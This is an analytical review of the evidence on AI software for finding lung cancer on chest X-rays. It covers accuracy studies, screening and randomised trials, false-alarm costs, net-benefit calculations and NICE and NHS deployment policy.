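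### Did any device beat the radiologists?

Three devices detected more of the visible cancers than the radiologists had reported, and four detected fewer. With 72 cancers, the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity are wide, at about 67% to 86% for the most sensitive device and 48% to 70% for the radiologists.

The larger problem is how the 2026 study defined a detection. The radiologists' 59.7% includes only reports that described a tumour. In the 2023 study, which drew on the same hospital and period, Maiter and colleagues counted any report that raised a suspicion of cancer, including those that mentioned a collapsed lobe or fluid around one lung. By that measure the radiologists found 80% of the visible cancers. At that rate they would have found about 58 of the 72 in the 2026 study, against 56 for the most sensitive device. The broader measure is closer to what matters in practice,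 because a patient with a suspiciously collapsed lobe needs a CT whether or not the report uses the word "tumour".

The narrow measure may also have left some of the devices' detections uncounted. AuntMinnie describes an 86-year-old woman whose X-ray showed the Golden S sign, a distinctive outline that forms when a central tumour collapses part of the lung. Three devices found nothing. Another outlined the right area but labelled it "segmental collapse", with nothing to suggest cancer. In a 77-year-old woman with two nodules, a device labelled the abnormality as an infection, which could lead a doctor to prescribe antibiotics and wait.

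The study also lacked a quantitative check of whether each device had marked the right spot. In 2023 the team had counted a mark in the wrong place as a miss. Without such a rule, a device that flags many patients can get credit for a cancer it didn't locate. Hall adds that all the X-rays came from one hospital and one type of X-ray machine, so the devices could rank differently elsewhere.

These results don't count about 12 cancers as misses because they were invisible on the X-ray even in hindsight. If the most sensitive device found none of them, its sensitivity for all confirmed cancers would be about 67%. The last patients had only six months of follow-up. Anyone diagnosed after follow-up ended, or at another hospital, would count as free of cancer.

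### Enriched tests of similar products

An earlier comparison included products from some of the same makers. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues tested seven nodule detectors on X-rays of 386 patients from seven hospitals as part of Project AIR, an independent Dutch evaluation (*Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection*, 2024). A chest radiologist used CT to decide who had a nodule. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Four out of seven AI algorithms offer better lung nodule detection*, 144 patients had one, or 37% of the test set.

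Seventeen human readers with varying experience averaged an AUC of 0.81 on 140 of the X-rays. Four products did better, with AUCs of 0.93 for Lunit, 0.90 for Annalise.ai, 0.88 for Oxipit and 0.86 for Milvue, according to HospiMedica's *AI Outperforms Human Readers in Detecting Lung Nodules on X-Rays*. The other three did not clearly differ from the readers.

Annalise.ai, Infervision, Milvue and Oxipit had products in both Project AIR and the Sheffield comparison. According to the software vendor RT Medical, the Sheffield results were anonymous, so readers can't tell how much each product declined there. A decline would be hard to interpret even if the products were named. Project AIR tested older versions, and its target was any nodule, so flagging a benign nodule counted as a success there and as a false alarm in Sheffield. The patients also came from different countries and different parts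 of the health system.

The overall AUCs were similar, with a highest value of 0.93 in Project AIR and 0.94 in Sheffield. AUC alone would not have shown a hospital how low PPV would be among family doctors' patients. A detector with 78% sensitivity and 88% specificity would have a PPV of 79% in Project AIR's mix of patients and 8% in Sheffield's.

The two studies also compared AI with different kinds of readers. Seven thoracic radiologists wrote 91% of the Sheffield reports, and such specialists are harder to outperform than a panel of mixed experience. A hospital where generalists read most chest X-rays might gain more from a good detector than Sheffield would.

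*Independent evaluation of the accuracy of 5 artificial intelligence software* (Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues, 2024) tested products in Moscow on 50 X-rays with a nodule and 50 without. The highest AUC was 0.956 based on the products' scores alone. It fell to 0.812 when three radiologists also checked whether each product had marked the nodule in the right place and called it a nodule.

Part of that drop comes from a change in how AUC was calculated. The first AUC used the full range of scores, while the second used only yes/no answers at the maker's threshold, which makes AUC the average of sensitivity and specificity. Since specificity was 100%, the best product's sensitivity must have been about 62%, which is fairly ordinary. The specificity is also uncertain, because even with no false alarms among about 50 scans, the true false-alarm rate could be 6%. At a cancer rate of 1.4%, that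 would mean a PPV of about 13%.

### Screening X-rays

The best-known screening result comes from X-rays that are now more than 20 years old. Yoo and colleagues, some of whom worked for Lunit, ran the company's detector on the first X-rays of 5,485 people in the US National Lung Screening Trial. According to the abstract, sensitivity was 94%, specificity 83% and PPV 3%.

The 94% figure is 32 of the 34 cancers that appeared as visible nodules. Radiologists in the trial also found 32 of the 34. Another 14 people were diagnosed with cancer within a year, and across all 48 the software found 36 (75%) and the radiologists 41 (85%). The software caught three cancers that the radiologists missed, but missed eight that they caught. It also raised about twice as many false alarms as the radiologists, roughly 910 against 460.

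Much of the gap came from the type of X-ray equipment. Computed radiography, which records the image on a plate that a separate machine then scans, gave poorer images in this trial than fully digital equipment.

| X-rays | Reader | Sensitivity, all cancers | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,485 | Software | 75% | 83% | 3.8% |
| All 5,485 | Radiologists | 85% | 92% | About 8% |
| 2,108 digital | Software | 76% | 91% | 9.1% |
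| 2,108 digital | Radiologists | 80% | 91% | 9.8% |
| 2,861 computed | Software | 68% | 77% | 1.9% |
| 2,861 computed | Radiologists | 89% | 91% | 6.3% |

On digital images the software performed about as well as the radiologists, although only 25 of those patients had cancer. Modern hospitals mostly use digital equipment, so the digital rows are the better guide to how the software would perform today. The results on the older images are still a useful warning, because the software had also trained on computed radiographs, though none from 2002 to 2004.

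Yoo and colleagues also tested the software on more balanced sets, randomly dropping people without cancer until there were one, two or three for each person with it. Sensitivity and specificity barely changed, but PPV calculated from their overall values would be 82% on the 1:1 set, compared with 3.8% among everyone screened.

A more recent study comes from Japan, where two doctors read each screening X-ray. Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, asked whether software could replace one of them. They had 320,329 X-rays from 155,503 people screened in Ishikawa between 2018 and 2020, but the main analysis used only 1,847. The numbers fell in two steps:

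1. The team kept the 2,882 X-rays that the two doctors had referred for further tests because of suspected lung cancer.
2. It then removed 1,035 of these. In some, two experts had done the reading, so there was no ordinary first reader to compare with. In others, the abnormality was outside the lung, or nobody could outline it afterwards.

Three research models from LPIXEL, which employs some of the study's authors, marked the suspicious area in 66%, 63% and 77% of the 1,847 X-rays. The first readers had flagged 59%. All three models met the study's standard for being no worse than a first reader, though all did poorly on the faintest abnormalities.

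These percentages measure agreement with the expert second reader's opinion, not sensitivity for cancer, because the team didn't check each case against biopsies or later diagnoses. Any cancer that both doctors missed is absent from the 1,847, so the software had no chance to find it. A first reader who correctly suspected a cancer that the expert dismissed also got no credit.

The design also makes it nearly impossible for the study to show harm from replacing the first reader with software, because the expert had flagged all 1,847 X-rays. If the expert worked independently, all of them would go for further tests even if the software flagged nothing. The study shows that the models mark many of the things that worry an expert, but it can't show how many more or fewer cancers a screening programme would find by using them.

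The team measured false alarms on a separate group of 5,784 X-rays that the doctors had called normal, from people who stayed free of lung cancer and other chest disease for at least two years. The models made 0.065 to 0.147 false marks per X-ray, compared with 0.002 for the first readers. The comparison favours the readers because their own programme had already judged these X-rays normal. The test also understates how many false alarms the software would raise in a clinic, because the group contains almost none of the old scars and other diseases that cause many of them there.

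Even so, the models' rates of false marks are a problem at this scale. Across all 320,329 X-rays, they would produce about 21,000 to 47,000 false marks, whereas doctors had referred only 2,882 of those X-rays for suspected lung cancer. An expert would have to dismiss nearly all the marks while staying alert to the few that matter. The study did not measure how long this would take or how many mistakes it would lead to.

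### Half a million routine X-rays

The largest of these studies looked for cancer on X-rays taken for any reason, such as an injury. Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports results from 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania, where software analysed 494,688 X-rays between January 2025 and August 2026. Radiologists reviewed the images, and an outside panel also reviewed the flagged ones. The hospitals selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up and found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers.

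That is 0.42 cancers per 1,000 X-rays, or about one in 2,400. Of the examinations selected for follow-up, 4.9% led to a cancer diagnosis. This is the PPV of the whole pathway, after people had reviewed the software's flags, so the software's own PPV could be much lower.

The presenter, Daniel Kvak, is chief technology officer of Carebot, a Czech company that makes chest X-ray software. In *Leveraging Deep Learning Decision-Support System in Specialized Oncology Center*, Kvak, Chromcová and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of Carebot's detector on 300 X-rays, 100 of them with lung lesions. It found 91 of the 100 but also flagged 45 of the 200 without lesions (22.5%). These results give a rough idea of how much work the reviewers may have done. If the hospitals used Carebot's software and it still flagged lesion-free patients at that rate, it would have flagged about 111,000 of these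 X-rays, and reviewers would have set aside roughly 96% of those flagged.

In the 2023 test, the detector flagged 19 of 100 normal X-rays and 26 of 100 that showed some other disease. The difference is in the direction expected from the spectrum effect, but it could be due to chance because the groups were so small.

The multinational study can't show how many of the 209 patients benefited from the software, because it had no comparison group of similar hospitals that didn't use it and no record of what each radiologist concluded before seeing its output. The cancers were "previously undiagnosed", but that doesn't mean a radiologist had missed them. Radiologists also read these X-rays and would have found some of the cancers without the software.

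The results also leave out missed cancers, so they give neither sensitivity nor true prevalence. The pathway's detection rate of one new cancer in 2,400 is a lower limit on how many patients had one, so calculations that use 0.042% as the cancer rate describe an extreme case. In the LungIMPACT trial, Woznitza and colleagues counted about 14 times as many cancers per X-ray. Some of that gap must come from differences between the patients, since family doctors in Britain mostly request X-rays for people with symptoms, but some could be cancers that the multinational pathway missed.

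Kvak argued that the software helps find cancer earlier. Among patients with a first diagnosis of lung cancer, 44.1% had stage I to III disease, compared with 29.3% of those whose cancer was already known or treated. But patients with previously known cancer are a poor comparison, because some will have been ill for years, giving the disease time to spread. A better comparison would be newly diagnosed patients at hospitals without the software.

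Of 189 patients with enough information, 45.5% were too young (under 55) or too old (over 75) for the Czech CT screening programme. It is still unclear whether finding these cancers helped, particularly for the oldest patients, who may be too frail for surgery.

### General vision-language models

These detectors were built to find abnormalities on medical images, while vision-language models produce text about an image. People can already upload an X-ray to a general chatbot. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six vision-language models by Mizuho Nishio and colleagues at Kobe University, published in August 2026. Some of the models were general and others specialised in chest X-rays. The team used the JSRT collection, which has 154 X-rays with a nodule and 93 without. Two radiologists judged whether each model's output reported a nodule.

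| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3% | 71% | 43.7% |
| RadVLM | 11% | 100% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 7.8% | 88.2% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 93.5% | 39.3% |
| MedGemma-4b-it | 5.2% | 100% | 40.9% |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.6% | 95.7% | 36.4% |

Nodules were present on 62% of the X-rays, so this test set was even more enriched than Project AIR's, but enrichment doesn't make up for missing most of the nodules. A program that labelled every X-ray as having a nodule would have been 62% accurate, much more accurate than any of the six models.

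LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but its nodule reports were no more accurate than chance. It reported a nodule on about 69 X-rays, and 42 of those (61%) had one, slightly below the 62% expected from picking X-rays at random. RadVLM was the only model that clearly did better than chance. All 17 of its nodule reports were correct, but it missed 137 nodules.

The instructions may explain some of these results. Five of the models received a prompt that asked for a concise report and didn't mention nodules, and the sixth received no text. A model might detect a nodule but leave it out of a short report, or might find it if asked about nodules directly. The test didn't include a specialised detector for comparison, but Goyal and colleagues' nodule detector reached an AUC of 0.90 on JSRT, so software can find many of these nodules. The six models are small or old by the standards of late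 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest general models now available.

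## Whether detection helps patients

None of these studies compared patients at hospitals that used the software with similar patients at hospitals that didn't, so they can't show whether a correct flag changed anyone's care. A person with lung cancer benefits from a flag only if four things happen after it.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The radiologist acts on the flag | The radiologist dismisses it as a false alarm, or had already seen the tumour, so the flag changes nothing |
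| A CT follows soon | The hospital has no free slot, or the result is slow to reach the patient |
| Treatment starts earlier | Waits for a clinic, a biopsy or a treatment decision use up the time saved |
| The patient lives longer or better | The cancer has already spread, the patient is too ill for treatment, or the tumour would never have caused harm |

If each step worked for 70% of the patients who reached it, only 24% of those with a correct flag would benefit.

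### Faster reports but no earlier diagnosis

LungIMPACT tested whether AI can speed up the middle steps. Woznitza and colleagues ran this randomised trial at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024, and analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors. Qure.ai's qXR software processed all of them. On randomly chosen days, it alerted staff to the X-rays it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report those first. On other days, staff worked through the queue as usual.

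Radiologists could see the software's marks on days with and without prioritisation, so the trial tested only the effect of prioritisation. If the marks helped radiologists notice tumours, they did so in both groups, and the comparison could not measure that benefit.

Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people, or 0.6% of X-rays. The times below are medians. A ratio below 1 means the step was faster with prioritisation.

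| Outcome | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray to report | 34 hours | 47 hours | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| X-ray to urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| X-ray to CT | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| X-ray to diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
| X-ray to treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) |

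Reports came 13 hours sooner on prioritisation days, but none of the later steps was significantly faster, and the stage of the cancers at diagnosis didn't differ. Reporting took two days out of a 46-day wait, so even instant reports would have saved only two days unless the later steps also sped up. In a statement from University College London Hospitals (UCLH, 2026), Woznitza said, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". Only 477 CTs took place within the 72 hours that English guidance allows, 241 on prioritisation days and 236 on the others.

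Woznitza and colleagues designed their trial to detect a 16% cut in the time to diagnosis, from 63 days to 53. The interval for time to diagnosis just includes a cut of that size, so their view that the trial conclusively showed no effect of prioritisation on this outcome is a little strong.

The result for CTs is more precise but harder to interpret, because the 53-day figure includes many scans unrelated to the X-ray. The team also looked only at CTs within 14 days and found a median of eight days in both groups. But if prioritisation moved a scan from day 20 to day 10, this median would hardly change, and the main effect would be one more scan within the 14 days. These early scans were more common on prioritisation days, at 3.4% of patients compared with 3.0%. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce, although the paper doesn't test it, and it could come from extra CTs as easily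 as from faster ones.

In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, but the trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the gain is uncertain. LungIMPACT allowed immediate review in both groups but didn't require it. Prioritisation might therefore work in a hospital that keeps CT slots free for flagged patients, but the free slots could then account for much of the gain.

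### Cancers that only the software marked

The most encouraging result for AI reading in LungIMPACT comes from an unplanned analysis that grouped the 558 cancers by whether the radiologist reported the X-ray as normal and whether the software classified it as normal.

| Radiologist's report | Software | Cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
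| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The software may have called some of the 53 X-rays in the third row abnormal for reasons other than the cancer, because "abnormal" here means any finding at all. An enlarged heart would count even if the software had marked nothing near the tumour. In another large British study, software called 43% of family doctors' X-rays abnormal. At that rate, it would mark about 37 of the 86 cancers with a normal report by coincidence, about 16 fewer than the 53 it did mark. This is only a rough guide, because people with lung cancer are older than most patients and tend to have more abnormalities.

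The radiologists could also see the software's marks when they wrote these reports. Some of the 53 probably failed at the first step because the software marked the cancer correctly but a radiologist rejected the mark. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reader made a definite error, and they plan to study the group further. The longer wait doesn't prove that the patients came to harm, since tumours that are hard to see tend to be smaller and take longer to diagnose anyway.

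The trial paper also gives a sensitivity and specificity for each type of finding, such as 79% and 78% for nodules. These rates cover only the X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed about at least one finding. The four counts behind each pair add up to 28,261, the number of those X-rays, and leave out the 65,065 on which the software and the report agreed. The software wrongly marked a nodule on 22% of the disputed X-rays without one. If it made no such mistakes on the X-rays where it agreed with the report, its false-positive rate for nodules across the whole trial would be about 6%, but nobody reviewed those X-rays.

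The abstract has a similar problem. It reports that expert review found something actionable in 6,750 of the disputed cases, but nobody reviewed 1,756 of those X-rays. The experts made recommendations for the other 4,994, and in 3,077 of these they recommended only that the family doctor follow up an incidental finding.

### More nodules in health check-ups

To learn whether AI reading finds more tumours, researchers have to withhold the software from some patients. *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population* (Nam, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) reports such a trial at a check-up centre in Seoul. Three radiologists read X-rays from 10,476 adults, using Lunit's software for a random half of them. The researchers counted people in whom a radiologist reported a nodule and a CT within three months confirmed that it was in category 4 of Lung-RADS, a scale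 for grading nodules on CT. In this study, category 4 meant a solid nodule larger than 8 mm or a partly solid one with a solid part larger than 6 mm, which was considered suspicious.

AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening* covers the results as first presented in 2022. With the software, radiologists detected such nodules in 31 of 5,238 people (0.59%). Without it, they detected them in 13 of 5,238 (0.25%). The difference is one more person with a detected nodule for about every 290 examined. The rate of false referrals was similar in the two groups.

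AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting* describes an editorial in which the radiologist William Auffermann notes that only 1.1% of the X-rays had an actionable nodule, compared with nearly half in some enriched tests. If the two groups had equal numbers of these nodules, the radiologists found about half of them with the software and a fifth without it.

This trial is good evidence that radiologists act on correct AI flags, even when suspicious nodules are rare. But it involved only one hospital and a few radiologists, who knew when they were using AI. AJMC's *Randomized prospective trial suggests AI improves lung cancer screening* also notes that the effect on reading time is unknown.

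### From a nodule to a longer life

Finding a suspicious nodule does not necessarily extend a patient's life. By the 2022 presentation, doctors had diagnosed lung cancer in 16 people in the AI group and eight in the other group. At least 20 of the 44 people with a detected nodule therefore had no lung cancer diagnosis by then. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

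If the software was responsible for the eight extra cancer detections, some of these patients might live longer because of it, while others might only learn of their cancer sooner. Others might be overdiagnosed, meaning that their tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and an operation would expose them to risk without benefit. All these patients count as successes in the detection rate, and the PLCO trial of yearly X-rays is a reminder that more detection need not mean fewer deaths. The Korean team plans a similar trial with chest CT that will also follow clinical outcomes, according to RSNA, the radiology society that publishes the journal.

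A trial large enough to measure an effect on survival among family doctors' patients may never happen. If AI reading led to an earlier diagnosis for one cancer patient in ten, and raised that patient's chance of living five years by ten percentage points, five-year survival among all the cancer patients would rise by one point, say from 10% to 11%. A trial would need roughly 15,000 people with cancer in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. At LungIMPACT's cancer rate, that would require about 2.5 million X-rays per group, more than family doctors in England request in a year.

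The practical alternative is to link separate studies, one showing how much AI speeds up diagnosis and another showing how much faster diagnosis improves survival. But *Artificial intelligence software for analysing chest X-ray images* (Colquitt, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) looked for the second kind of study and found no published evidence connecting speed through the diagnostic pathway with stage at diagnosis or survival. Stage at diagnosis would be a useful intermediate measure for future trials. A fall in late-stage cancers would be more convincing than a rise in early-stage ones, because overdiagnosis can increase the number of early-stage cancers found without helping anyone.

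### The price of false alarms

Every false alarm that a radiologist accepts leads to a CT for someone without lung cancer. Based on its balanced test, the Edinburgh detector would raise 663 false alarms per 10,000 patients at a cancer rate of 1.4%. In LungIMPACT, about 320 patients per 10,000 had a CT within 14 days. A hospital that scanned everyone the detector wrongly flagged could therefore do three times as many early CTs, and patients with cancer would wait in the same queue. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews at the LungIMPACT hospitals. In it, one radiologist compares same-day CTs to squeezing a balloon, because they delay something else.

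At the Sheffield team's price of about £120 per CT, those 663 scans would cost £80,000, or £600 for each cancer flagged. The software also costs money. Woznitza and colleagues cite a Scottish evaluation in which the new service added £3.59 to the cost of each X-ray, although the hospital hired staff and changed its pathway at the same time.

The radiation from one CT scan is a small risk, but a falsely flagged patient takes it for no benefit. The scan may also reveal harmless nodules that need repeat scans. It may even find a tiny, slow-growing tumour that the X-ray didn't show, so a false alarm can lead to overdiagnosis too.

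Anxiety is harder to measure. For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed people involved in RADICAL, a Glasgow trial of qXR in which hospital staff could contact patients directly to arrange an urgent CT. A radiographer estimated that about 10% of patients made a "panic phone call". The calls became less frequent after family doctors were reminded to warn patients that a CT might follow. Patients in the focus groups preferred a few anxious days to weeks of uncertainty. But only eight patients took part, two with lung cancer and six with a normal X-ray. None had experienced a false alarm, so the focus groups did not include the patients with the most reason to object.

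False alarms also change how radiologists read X-rays, and some defer to the software. Stavropoulou and colleagues found that radiographers tended to go along with a flag even when they suspected it was wrong, because they would be responsible if they dismissed it and it turned out to be right. In Glasgow, a radiologist described seeking second opinions on young patients' X-rays that they would otherwise have called normal. Another had seen less experienced colleagues order CTs based on the software's report without examining the X-rays closely enough.

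If most flags are wrong, a reader may dismiss a correct one. When the software flags nothing, the reader can become less careful with an X-ray that does show cancer. LungIMPACT's readers said they could dismiss most false marks quickly, so these marks may take up little time. But three of the Glasgow radiologists, who all read many chest X-rays, said the software slowed them down. One estimated a drop from 1,500 reports a week to 1,400.

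### When a CT is worth doing

Net benefit puts the cancers found and the false alarms on one scale. It starts from a threshold probability *p*ₜ, the risk of cancer at which a CT is only just worthwhile. Someone with a threshold of 10% would accept ten CTs to find one cancer. Nine of those are needless, so each false alarm cancels one-ninth of a cancer found. In general,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

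where TP and FP are the true and false positives and N is the number of patients. Giving nobody a CT has a net benefit of zero.

At a cancer rate of 1.4%, the Edinburgh detector's sensitivity of 95.0% and specificity of 93.3% give 133 true positives (TP) and 663 false positives (FP) per 10,000 patients. The table gives net benefit as the equivalent number of cancers found per 10,000 patients with no false alarms.

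| Threshold | Needless CTs accepted per cancer | CT for flagged patients | CT for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 126 | 40 |
| 5% | 19 | 98 | −379 |
| 10% | 9 | 59 | −956 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 16 | −1,600 |
| 20% | 4 | −33 | −2,325 |

Net benefit reaches zero when 133 = 663 × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ), which gives

*p*ₜ = 133 / (133 + 663) = 16.7%

The cancer risk at which the benefits and harms of acting on the detector's flags balance always equals its PPV, here about 17%. Acting on the flags therefore does more good than harm only for people who think a CT is worthwhile at a lower risk than that, as most doctors probably do.

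A hospital already has radiologists, so the detector has to improve on them. At the sensitivity and specificity of Sheffield's radiologists, reports alone would find 84 of the 140 cancers and raise 138 false alarms. If the hospital instead scanned the patients the detector flagged, it would find 49 more cancers and raise 525 more false alarms. Using the detector this way is worthwhile only at a threshold below about 9%. If the detector's specificity fell to 80% in a real clinic, the limit would be under 3%. Even this comparison is biased in the detector's favour, because its sensitivity comes from an easier set of patients and the radiologists' figure counts only reports that described a tumour.

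The threshold also depends on how much patients benefit from having a cancer found. The odds *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ) equal the harm of a needless CT divided by the benefit of a CT to someone with cancer. Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 10% learns that half the patients whose cancers the detector finds gain nothing from having them found. The average benefit halves, so the odds double from 1/9 to 2/9 and the threshold rises to 18%. At that threshold the detector's net benefit is negative, although its accuracy hasn't changed. A hospital that is unsure how detection affects survival therefore can't be sure how many false alarms to accept.

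### NICE and the case for deployment

In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on which treatments and technologies to use, considered AI for chest X-rays requested by family doctors. Colquitt and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found no study that met their criteria, which required a comparison of radiologists with and without the software in these patients. NICE's *Committee discussion* explains why the committee gave little weight to the available studies. All were retrospective, many were small, and some used enriched data or left out poor-quality images. The committee also expected patients in hospital or emergency departments to have more advanced disease that is easier to see.

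NICE's *Recommendations* call for more research on 13 products, including qXR, Annalise CXR and Lunit INSIGHT CXR. NICE says NHS hospitals should not use them for clinical decisions until there is more evidence. Hospitals that already have the software may keep it if they evaluate it properly and a clinician also reviews each X-ray. NICE wants to know how the software affects the number of CTs, the time to diagnosis, costs, and accuracy when a radiologist uses it. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays* makes the developers responsible for ensuring that these data are collected.

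By February 2025, NICE had removed a product called Red dot, which is no longer available in the UK, and renumbered the guidance without changing its recommendations. In February 2026, ministers referred chest X-ray software to NICE again, this time for a programme under which the NHS pays for selected technologies in the same way as medicines, according to Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026). NICE describes the referral as "subject to further evidence". Software for prostate cancer has moved faster. Draft guidance in December backed five products, according to Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026).

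In June 2026, without waiting for NICE, the UK government announced £20 million to put chest X-ray software in every NHS trust in England by 2029. About half already had it. The announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, argues that demand for scans is growing faster than radiology departments can easily handle, that waiting for a result is distressing, and that early data show radiologists analyse scans in four days on average with the software. It compares this with eight days "for the most complex cases previously", so it may be comparing an average with the slowest group. It describes no comparison hospitals, and in LungIMPACT a shorter wait for a report did not lead to earlier diagnosis.

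LungIMPACT's hospitals already reported X-rays within about two days, so supporters can fairly reply that AI could save far more time at a hospital with a backlog of several weeks. Staff in Glasgow believed that patients with suspicious X-rays were reaching CT sooner, although that hospital service had also changed how it arranged the scans. A faster all-clear also has some value for the large majority of patients who don't have cancer, even if it has no effect on survival. Cancer Research UK welcomed the money but warned that AI can speed up diagnosis only with enough staff, enough capacity and well-designed pathways. The LungIMPACT team reached a similar conclusion.

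Another argument for deployment is that software can catch tumours that radiologists miss. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that a version of qXR detected 26.7% of the missed cancers in a study at a hospital in Cleveland. The published percentages fit a total of 15 patients, which would mean the software found four of the cancers. The cases came from a database for teaching trainee radiologists, and all the patients had cancer, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. Qure.ai's chief medical officer said that using such software routinely would "substantially reduce missed diagnoses". Four cancers are too few to support that claim, but they show that the software can detect some tumours that radiologists miss.

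NICE's committee thought the most promising use of AI might be to identify normal X-rays with high confidence so that staff can deal with them quickly. This would save time without adding CT scans, but a missed cancer would do more harm because a wrong all-clear could delay the diagnosis by months.

Trusts can evaluate the software while using it, and NICE expects those that received money from the earlier £21 million fund to do so. This has gone slowly so far. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2026) could not study the software in practice because hospitals were late in deploying it. The main results of the Glasgow trial and LungIMPACT's economic analysis, which will also compare using AI with not using it, should fill some of the gaps that NICE listed in 2023.
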